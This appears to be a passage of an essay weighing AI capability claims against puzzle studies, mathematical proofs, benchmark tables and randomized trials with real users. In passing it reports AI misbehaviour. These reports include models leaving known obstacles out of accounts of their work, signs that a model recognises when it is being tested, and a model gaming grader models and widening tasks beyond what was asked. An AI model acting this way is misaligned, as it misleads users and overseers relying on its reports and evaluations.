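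Lawsen's objection about output limits is less successful. At roughly ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, but most models failed before nine. Lawsen suggested that the models cut long lists short by choice, and quoted one model's output about stopping to avoid making the answer too long. That can't explain early illegal moves, and Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the 15-disk solution, and nearly all the programs were correct, though he ran few trials. The models could evidently state the method, but Apple found that they could not reliably carry it out move by move.

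Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so the length of the answer was no longer an obstacle, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that have solutions, it reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. The hard puzzles were small ones with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work.

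A collapse of this kind doesn't require reasoning to break down. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 255 moves without error in 77% of attempts and 1,023 moves in only 36%. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that real errors are not independent, and proposed a formula in which small inaccuracies build up until they tip the model into a wrong token:

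*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here *a* is the share of correct answers, *c* the length of the task, *r* a rate of background noise and *q* the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to *a* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)). With *r* at 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. On a graph, the model seems to lose its ability quite suddenly, even though the noise rate stays the same. The formula fitted most of the results from some 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, though it failed completely on one task. It doesn't explain why the thinking models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

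Later models got much further. In a test of how many simple steps a model can carry out in one turn, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) recorded 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. The system gave each model call a single move to work out and chose the answer by a vote among repeated calls.

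Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the instances, though every model failed on the hardest levels of some puzzles. The researchers treat an abrupt drop in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually. But their paper also includes a formula that multiplies the success rates of each step, which predicts a sharp drop for any solver that makes occasional mistakes, as a person writing out 1,023 moves by hand probably would.

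*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that letting the models run code removes most of the problem. Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out the use of code, comparing it to a student using software in an integration exam meant to test understanding. That rule is fair for studying how a model reaches an answer, but a buyer gets the model together with its tools. The puzzles are therefore good evidence that the models of 2025 followed long procedures unreliably, but weak evidence about whether "reasoning" is the wrong word.

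### Mathematics, from the Erdős claim to the Riemann hypothesis

The three readings are easier to tell apart in mathematics, because a proof is either valid or not. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the hundreds of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, called the post a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that already had the answers. Weil deleted the post.

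The solutions were correct, and finding obscure papers is useful. The problem was the word "found", which can mean "discovered" or "looked up", and readers of a post about unsolved problems would naturally assume the first. It may be impossible to tell from the output alone whether a model looked up a proof or invented it.

In 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had "autonomously solved a prominent open problem", which it described as the first such case. Futurism contrasted that claim with the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, in which more than 150 experts told governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities. The experts also warned of a "strong commercial incentive" to overstate what products can do, The Next Web reports. Harris, a co-author of the declaration, objected in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that industry publicity distorts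 the purpose of mathematics, which is to expand human understanding. The incentive is real, and the Erdős post is a good example of the overstatement it encourages. However, the advice to discount the hype was out of date within three months as a guide to what AI could do.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem is whether the standard equations for a flowing fluid can break down. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) explains that OpenAI's internal model showed they can when an outside force acts on the fluid. On 7 September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced a related result, obtained with Levent Alpöge, and accused OpenAI of misconduct. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's comparison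 with the chess match in which the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

On 20 November, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, tightly limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a known estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and confirmed it the next day.

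News outlets disagreed about who had done the thinking. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits AI in its title, while Williams's title credits the mathematician. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) comes closest to Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

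The proof puts the claim about results beyond reasonable doubt, since generations of mathematicians had failed to find one. It reveals little about whether Claude's process resembles a mathematician's. It also supports one substitution claim, because nobody has to read the 17 million lines to trust them. But that trust comes from the checking programs and would be the same whatever had produced the lines. The sales manager has no such program to check her report. Even for the proof, Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, people still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis.

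### Problem-solving as a proxy for understanding

The Riemann proof has brought mathematicians little understanding so far. Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, had warned of this on 11 September. In a joint declaration, which Tao (2026) introduced in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. They regard solving problems as only a tool and a proxy for the main goal, conceptual understanding, according to the summary in 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). Solving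 a famous problem used to be a good proxy because the solution usually brought a new insight or method. Mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea, sometimes for decades, until students could learn it. A company that pursues solutions for their own sake can get them without producing such ideas.

The medallists also complained that rushed announcements left no time to identify what was new or to credit earlier work. A month later, in *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) made the same complaint about a mass release by OpenAI. She counted 372 results across 719 documents, some with serious errors.

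In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that understanding has always been selective. Mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have never fully understood, and the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully understand. Nguyen sees a machine-checked proof as one more tool to build on. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, also accepts the distinction between results and understanding, but says that universities and journals have rewarded output for decades and can hardly blame machines for becoming good at producing it.

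Nguyen's argument fits part of the Riemann case well. Number theorists have published many results that assume the hypothesis, and these now hold without the assumption. But most number theorists already believed the hypothesis and hoped a proof would show why it was true. Henry Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that the reasons also have practical value, because people who lack them cannot work out what to ask next. According to the medallists, even a correct and original idea from AI does not come alive until mathematicians develop it and connect it to what they already know.

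## From test scores to "expert-level" and "AGI"

Few claims about AI come with a proof that a computer can check. Companies usually support claims about a model's general ability with a table of test scores, and someone has to decide whether those scores justify a word such as "expert" or "AGI". OpenAI's leaders have used both words at launches, and their reasoning for each is partly sound.

### The "PhD-level expert"

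When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was like "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". He said using GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student, and GPT-4 like talking to a college student.

Test scores gave some support to Altman's impression. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) presents 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who held or were studying for doctorates. Other experts in the same subject answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other subjects answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour on each question. GPT-5 scored more than 85% on a selected part of the set. "PhD-level" is a defensible description of that result, since GPT-5 scored higher than specialists on questions that outsiders usually get wrong even with web access.

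Altman's sentence goes beyond the scores in two ways. He says "anything", but the scores cover only three sciences. And universities award doctorates for original research, which begins with finding a question worth asking, whereas GPQA provides the question and four possible answers.

Within days of the launch, users were sharing a conversation in which GPT-5 counted three b's in "blueberry". The mistake isn't evidence about the model's ability in chemistry, but it does affect how far people can rely on the model. People guess what an expert can do from what they have already seen the expert do, and anyone who can explain a chemical reaction can also count letters. It is unsafe to assume the same of a model. A month later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, a competitor, called talk of PhD-level intelligence "nonsense" because the models of the time had some abilities at that level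 but also made simple mistakes in school mathematics.

GPQA has since lost most of its value for comparing models. In the tables that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, all six models scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on it.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

At the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", Axios reports. But Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself did not officially call the model AGI, and only days earlier Altman had dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term". The term made headlines even though OpenAI had made no claim that anyone could test.

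OpenAI's 2018 charter has a definition of AGI that could serve as a test: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A good argument for Brockman's view would be that Astra looks a lot like such a system in its range of ability and its freedom to act. It reached the top of tests that researchers had designed to be hard for machines, in areas as different as games and mathematics. It also works directly in ordinary software, whereas earlier assistants told a person what to do next.

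The scores in OpenAI's launch post support some of this argument more than the rest:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | Best model from another lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out how unfamiliar games work and win them | 99.9% | 30.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer (offline tasks, partial credit) | 72.6% | 70.2% |
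| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out professional work in many steps | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical jobs at a command line | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Internal data science tasks | Carry out data analysis chosen by OpenAI | 40.9% | 34.7% |

Astra's scores tend to fall as the tests get closer to paid work, though there are exceptions, such as 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. The charter's standard is outperforming humans, but OpenAI's tables give scores only for models, so Astra's 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam does not show whether it meets that standard. Astra would be ahead if professionals given the same tasks and time scored 50%, but well behind if they scored 90%. The post's only comparison with people is on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra beat a human baseline for efficient play on 96% of the levels.

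The charter also makes no exception for economically valuable physical work, such as nursing and plumbing. AI is improving quickly at physical work, but from a lower level. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who regularly reviews new models, reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on a robotics benchmark where the previous best was 20%.

A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, made a narrower promise that is easier to test: "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." This is an explicit claim of substitution, and OSWorld 2.0 is the natural test of it. Astra scored 72.6%, including credit for partly completed tasks, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. That result supports the still impressive claim that Astra can do many things on a computer, but not that it can do anything a user can.

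ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, called Astra's result a step change but said that topping the benchmark does not prove AGI. R&D World reports its reason: the games are bounded and deterministic, so the same move always has the same effect, while real tasks are open-ended. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the labs, accepted that Astra was probably a real advance. Marcus (2026), *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, makes the same point about the benchmark and predicts that the model will do best where a computer can check the answer. The published scores therefore leave the charter's question open. On this evidence, the "AGI era" is a defensible opinion about where the technology is heading, but it poorly describes what OpenAI measured.

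### From a score to a claim

Suppose someone hears that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and concludes that it learns new things as well as a person does. Whether that is true depends on the test's tasks and scoring, whom the model was compared with and with what resources, whether it had seen the answers before, and whether winning these games amounts to learning in general.

A test is a sample of tasks, and a company can only generalise from it to tasks of the same sort. GPQA samples three sciences, and ARC-AGI-3 samples games with fixed rules. A sample can also be too small to show which of two models is better. OpenAI reports scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 of 97.6% for Astra and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These percentages match 40 and 36 right answers out of 41. If the set has 41 problems, the ten-point lead is a difference of four problems, and two equally able models would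 differ by at least that much about one time in five.

Grading is simple when a program can check a number or a move. For open-ended answers, companies often use another model as the grader. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade both its own models and Anthropic's on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical conversations, and adjusted the scores for length. This isn't evidence of bias, but a model can learn to give answers that such graders score highly. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra has learned to do this, and thinks it sometimes expands a task beyond what the user asked for as a result.

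The meaning of a score also depends on who the model is compared with. ARC Prize paid its human participants $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. They are a reasonable baseline for puzzles that nobody has seen before, but a claim of expertise would need a comparison with specialists. OpenAI left Claude Fable out of its comparison on three biology and chemistry tests because the model refused most of the questions. The refusals would matter to a laboratory choosing a product, but they don't show that Fable's biology answers would be less accurate.

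Scores also depend on the resources a model is given. To play a game, a model needs a harness, the software that presents the task to it and passes on its moves. It usually also has an effort setting, which controls how much it writes before acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for six effort settings under two harnesses. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% under the first harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 98.6% under the second, at a cost of $17,332. At low effort, it scored 17.5% under the first harness. The 99.9% in OpenAI's headline came from the second harness at the "high" setting. According to a footnote, the company reports each model's best score at any effort.

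OpenAI disclosed that it had used its own harness. It said the harness changed two settings to match real use more closely and did not target the benchmark. That is a fair defence, since customers use OpenAI's software too. But the footnote covers only Astra, and the table puts Astra's 99.9% next to 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Even 62.7% is twice Opus 5's score, so Astra's lead is not in doubt, but the size of that lead depends heavily on the harness, which most readers won't know about.

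A high score means less if the test questions were in the model's training data, which can easily happen when models are trained on much of the internet. To its credit, OpenAI checked for this after Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws were old enough to have appeared in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that were at most three months old. Astra scored 39%. The drop can't be attributed entirely to training data, because some of the newer flaws may not allow a full attack. Astra also had a larger lead on the newer test over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed a limit on the number of steps. The perfect score therefore overstated how close Astra was to mastering the skill, but the claim of a large advance was right.

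The remaining assumption concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A typing test measures typing speed accurately, but it is a poor way to choose a sales analyst. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity. Many benchmarks were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, but its definition was disputed or missing. Others also tested a second skill, for instance by failing a model that solved a puzzle but gave the answer in the wrong format. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models, although such tests are needed to interpret a gap like the four problems on FrontierMath.

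"Alignment" roughly means that a model does what people intend, but the word can cover several measurements. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra 37.6% for alignment on a benchmark of professional work, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting on healthcare and insurance tasks and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz, who quotes the result, considers the same model "pretty misaligned" because it pursues things the user did not ask for. Both assessments could be right, because asking for permission and sticking to the task are different behaviors.

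### Tests built from whole jobs

Benchmark designers have tried to make tests more like work by using actual work tasks. GDPval is useful because it compares models with professionals on the same task. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons in December 2025, up from 47.6% for the best model three months earlier. OpenAI included a second version of GDPval, marked as internal, among the benchmarks for GPT-6.2.

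The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 whole projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as animations, architectural drawings and data dashboards. A typical project took a person more than eleven hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. At publication, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5, which Altman had called a PhD-level expert twelve weeks earlier, succeeded on 1.7%.

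The labs have long since replaced the models behind those percentages, so the figures don't show what AI can do now. They are more useful for comparison with GDPval, because the two tests appeared within weeks of each other and covered the same generation of models. Both used real professional work and human judges, yet GDPval suggested near-parity with professionals and the freelance test suggested almost complete failure. GDPval's tasks were shorter and came with full instructions, and most called for a document. The freelance projects were longer and often needed video, sound or three-dimensional files, and one corrupted file could ruin a delivery. A company could have honestly quoted either result, and its choice would have given readers opposite ideas of whether AI could do people's jobs.

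Agents' Last Exam is one of the tests that labs now quote most prominently for this purpose. It covers multi-step professional work, and the best scores have risen steadily. Astra scored 59.3% in September, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported a gain of 5.2 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, which would bring it to 64.5% if the baseline is the 59.3% score. That would still be well short of full marks. We can't tell from the score alone whether the model is already a better worker than the average professional, because that depends on how professionals would do on the same exam.

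### Research calculations in physics

There is much better evidence than exam scores for the claim that models can match experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. Astra got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. The problems were unpublished, so it could not have memorised the answers. Several of its answers at first counted as wrong because of errors in the human solutions.

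If anything, "PhD-level" understates the model's ability at this kind of work. Few people with a doctorate could do these calculations across the range of a field, and none could do them for $3. When GPT-6.2 came out, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that users could now have a model that "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains" for $20 a month. These results and the year's mathematical proofs make his statement reasonable, and "in some domains" is a much better description than "in anything".

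The model answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly. If they are a fair sample of such calculations, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from almost zero to about one in ten. A physicist can often catch an error by testing the formula on a case with a known answer.

The calculations were also well defined, so a person had already done the work of posing the problem. Evidence on whether AI can do that part of research is mixed. R&D World describes an experiment in which AI agents worked as independent researchers for six days with budgets of $3,000. They reviewed the literature, ran experiments and wrote papers, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and the papers were rejected. Newer results are more favourable. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had models design experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems while a separate coding agent carried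 them out. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the recruited human experts on each problem. GPT-6.2 Astra has since set a new record on the test, though Mowshowitz cautions that leakage may have helped and that the test may measure experimental design more than "research taste". Even so, it is no longer safe to assume that only humans can choose what to try.

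### The launch of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, with comparisons of nearly every type discussed so far. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) summarises the main ones. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. It also more than doubled Fable's pass rate on Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal assignments, at about a sixth of the cost. OpenAI believed Astra to be the best model in the world for scientists.

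On Agents' Last Exam, Astra scored 64.5% and Fable scored 59.0%, but OpenAI noted that Fable's score leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in. If Fable had completed all nine perfectly, its score would have risen by 9 × (1 − 0.59) / *N*, or about 3.7 / *N*, where *N* is the total number of tasks. That would close the 5.5-point gap only if *N* were 67 or less. On a test with several hundred tasks, the exclusion would hardly matter.

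Willison (2026) reports in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that Astra and Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the twentyfold cost difference behind the 5% figure must come mostly from how many tokens each model used. Mowshowitz found the first graph in OpenAI's post comical because it showed Fable at maximum effort, a setting he assumed there was no reason to use. He also thought OpenAI had selected its graphs to make such gaps look as large as possible.

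Outside measurements support the general claim of efficiency. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, which compiles the index, ranks Astra second to Fable 5.2. It also finds that OpenAI's models offer the best score for the money at most price levels. According to Mowshowitz, Fable's lead disappears when users turn its effort down by one step, and both models then score 62. So Astra is cheap for what it does, and the choice between the two depends on whether a buyer needs the few extra points Fable scores at the higher effort setting.

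Some tests support OpenAI's claim about scientists, but others don't. Artificial Analysis confirms that Astra leads on Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers the practical steps of computer-based research. Fable leads on factual knowledge and on CritPt, a test of reasoning in physics. A biologist who needs to process data could therefore reasonably choose a different model from a theorist working on a conjecture.

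The legal result shows why companies should report pass rates alongside ratios. A pass rate can double from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%, and only the second change would affect how a law firm works. Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, said in a supporting quotation that GPT-6.2 Astra completed over three times as many tasks on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark as GPT-6 Astra had. Since no model can complete more than 100% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra must have completed fewer than a third. Yet in September Grupen had praised that model for approaching legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does". He may have been right about its approach, but a customer who read only that quotation would not have known that the model failed most of the benchmark's tasks.

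Early users had different complaints. Theo Browne, a software developer who tried the model before release, asked it to make a new level for a video game. Two hours later, it had stopped to ask him which of two file names one of its own helper programs was using, which he could not have known. Willison, who quotes this from Browne's feedback letter to OpenAI, described early reactions as mixed. He found Astra's work on his own animation test weaker than that of Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. By the end of the month, Mowshowitz judged most feedback negative. He thought the model solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted.

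These are individual reports, and annoyed people write more than satisfied ones. But Altman partly agreed on launch day, writing that OpenAI had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with" and would prioritize this in future releases. He maintained that their intelligence was extraordinary. The complaints are consistent with the scores, because benchmark tasks with full instructions do little to test whether a model can find out what someone wants or explain what it is doing.

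OpenAI's own safety tests found a more serious problem. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they described their work, according to OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The card covers this on a page titled "Blocker Deception". OpenAI says that instructions it has added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

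For someone who delegates work, this matters more than a few points on an exam. Suppose the sales manager's model can't open the file with the northern region's figures, fills the gap with an estimate and doesn't mention it. A grader who sees only the finished report, which reads well, might give it full marks. To find the problem, the manager would have to check every figure against its source, whereas a one-line warning would have shown her where to look. A model can therefore get better at producing reports while its reports take longer to check.

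### What an announcement would have to disclose

Each of these difficulties has a remedy that would take a company a line or two. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard of this sort in *STREAM*, for tests of chemical and biological abilities. They ask developers to report how they built and graded a test, how they got the best performance out of the model, how people did on it, and how they interpreted the result. Nothing in that list is peculiar to biology. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra supplies part of it, and outside sources fill some of the gaps:

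| What a reader needs | In the GPT-6 Astra launch post | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks and margin of error | The number for the test of recent software flaws; no margins | Usually the benchmark's own paper |
| Effort, harness and cost | Best score at any effort, with a note on the ARC-AGI-3 harness | ARC Prize lists each setting; Artificial Analysis compares costs |
| Tasks left out, and answers from substitute models | Footnotes | Leaderboards, for some tests |
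| Human results on the same tasks | ARC-AGI-3 only | GDPval, for office documents |
| Differences between the tested model and the product | A general warning, and a note that the cybersecurity tests ran without the usual safeguards | System cards, for safety |
| Failures that the user would not notice | Rates of false statements about the model's own abilities | The GPT-6.2 system card, on omitted obstacles |

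OpenAI deserves credit for the footnotes, because nobody could have worked out most of the qualifications above without them. But news stories and advertisements repeat the "99.9%" and leave out the footnote about the harness. Some qualifications belong next to the number and would take little space there, such as "99.9% with our own software, 63% with the standard set-up".

System cards are the best source on how a model misbehaves, and the report on omitted obstacles is a good example of a company publishing something that does not help sales. They are less useful for judging a claim about expertise, because they mainly cover dangers such as biological weapons and have less on ordinary work such as spreadsheets. The company also designs most of the tests and decides how to present the results, though Mowshowitz's account of the GPT-6.2 card includes findings by the UK government's AI Security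 Institute that he files under "Misaligned!". OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. If a model behaves more carefully during tests, the results will make it look better than it is, whoever runs the tests.

Independent evaluators avoid the conflict of interest but depend on labs for access. Marcus complains that enthusiasts got early access to GPT-6 Astra and sceptics did not, which he calls sound marketing that often misleads. Browne's letter shows that early access doesn't guarantee praise. The timing still favours the company, because most people form their first impression of a model at launch, when coverage relies on the company's own numbers and chosen quotations. Artificial Analysis published its ranking on the day GPT-6.2 came out, so independent results can be ready by launch if a lab gives evaluators early access.

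Evaluators mostly run the same kind of test as the labs, but with better controls. They can tell a buyer that Astra and Fable both score 62 points, and what each costs, but not whether the model's answers to the sales manager will mark guessed figures as guesses.

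## What people achieve when they use the models

Benchmark tasks come with full instructions, but in ordinary use people decide what to tell the model, which parts of its answer to believe and how much time to spend. In several randomized trials, people did no better with AI than without it, although the model alone did well on similar tasks. The trials are recent, but most of the models in them are already out of date.

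### Medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an Oxford-led trial in which 1,298 adults in the UK read about medical problems that might arise at home. In one of the ten cases, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the cases and agreed on the right action, and four others listed the relevant conditions.

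Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant an internet search or their own knowledge.

Given the full cases, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

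The transcripts show where the information went missing:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole case | Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The drop between the columns came partly from users leaving out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message included only some of the symptoms. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more later. A doctor would have asked about the others, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

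About half of the remaining right answers came up in the conversation but were missing from the participant's final list. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were right. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. Some of the mistakes came from the models. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

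Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without real users would have predicted these results. They scored the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% while users' success rate was below 20%. They then had a language model play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their success rates across the cases were unrelated to those of real people. A company that tested its medical chatbot only on exams and simulated patients would have missed the difficulty real users had.

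Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which doctors, despite their medical training, did worse with an AI's help than the AI did alone. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, a language model improved physicians' diagnoses only slightly.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so the models are more than two years old. Bean and colleagues nevertheless write on their website that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The word "still" is hard to justify with models that old. The advice about searching fits the results for naming conditions, but the groups were equally good at deciding what to do, which matters more to a patient. In the paper, the researchers are more careful: they expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether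 people using them would do better too.

The percentages probably don't apply to the assistants of late 2026. A model could prevent much of the first loss by prompting users for the information a doctor would ask for, and much of the second by giving fewer and better suggestions. A company would need another trial with real people to claim that its assistant now does this, because the exams and simulations didn't reveal the problem last time.

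### Experienced software developers

In the medical trial, people with AI did worse than the AI alone. Software developers in a 2025 trial did worse with AI than without it, but thought they had done better. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran the trial for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

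Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Choosing the tasks beforehand matters because AI can help a developer write more code or finish more small jobs without getting more done. When they could use AI, the developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

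The trial measured the change in completion time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval, 2% to 39%), so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without it took about 119. The developers had predicted 76 minutes, and after the study they believed AI had cut the time to 80. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted 61 and 62 minutes, respectively. The developers had recorded the time for each task themselves, so their overall impression contradicted their own records.

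Developers often used AI when the coin toss allowed it, though they didn't have to. They may have been willing to spend more time because waiting for a model is less tiring than writing code, but the trial measured only time.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers already knew the code well. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues therefore warned against concluding that AI was useless in other settings, or that later models would not speed up the same developers.

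METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because of who took part and what they worked on.

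More developers than before had refused to join the trial because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. If AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and the developer submits only the rest, the trial will show that AI has no effect.

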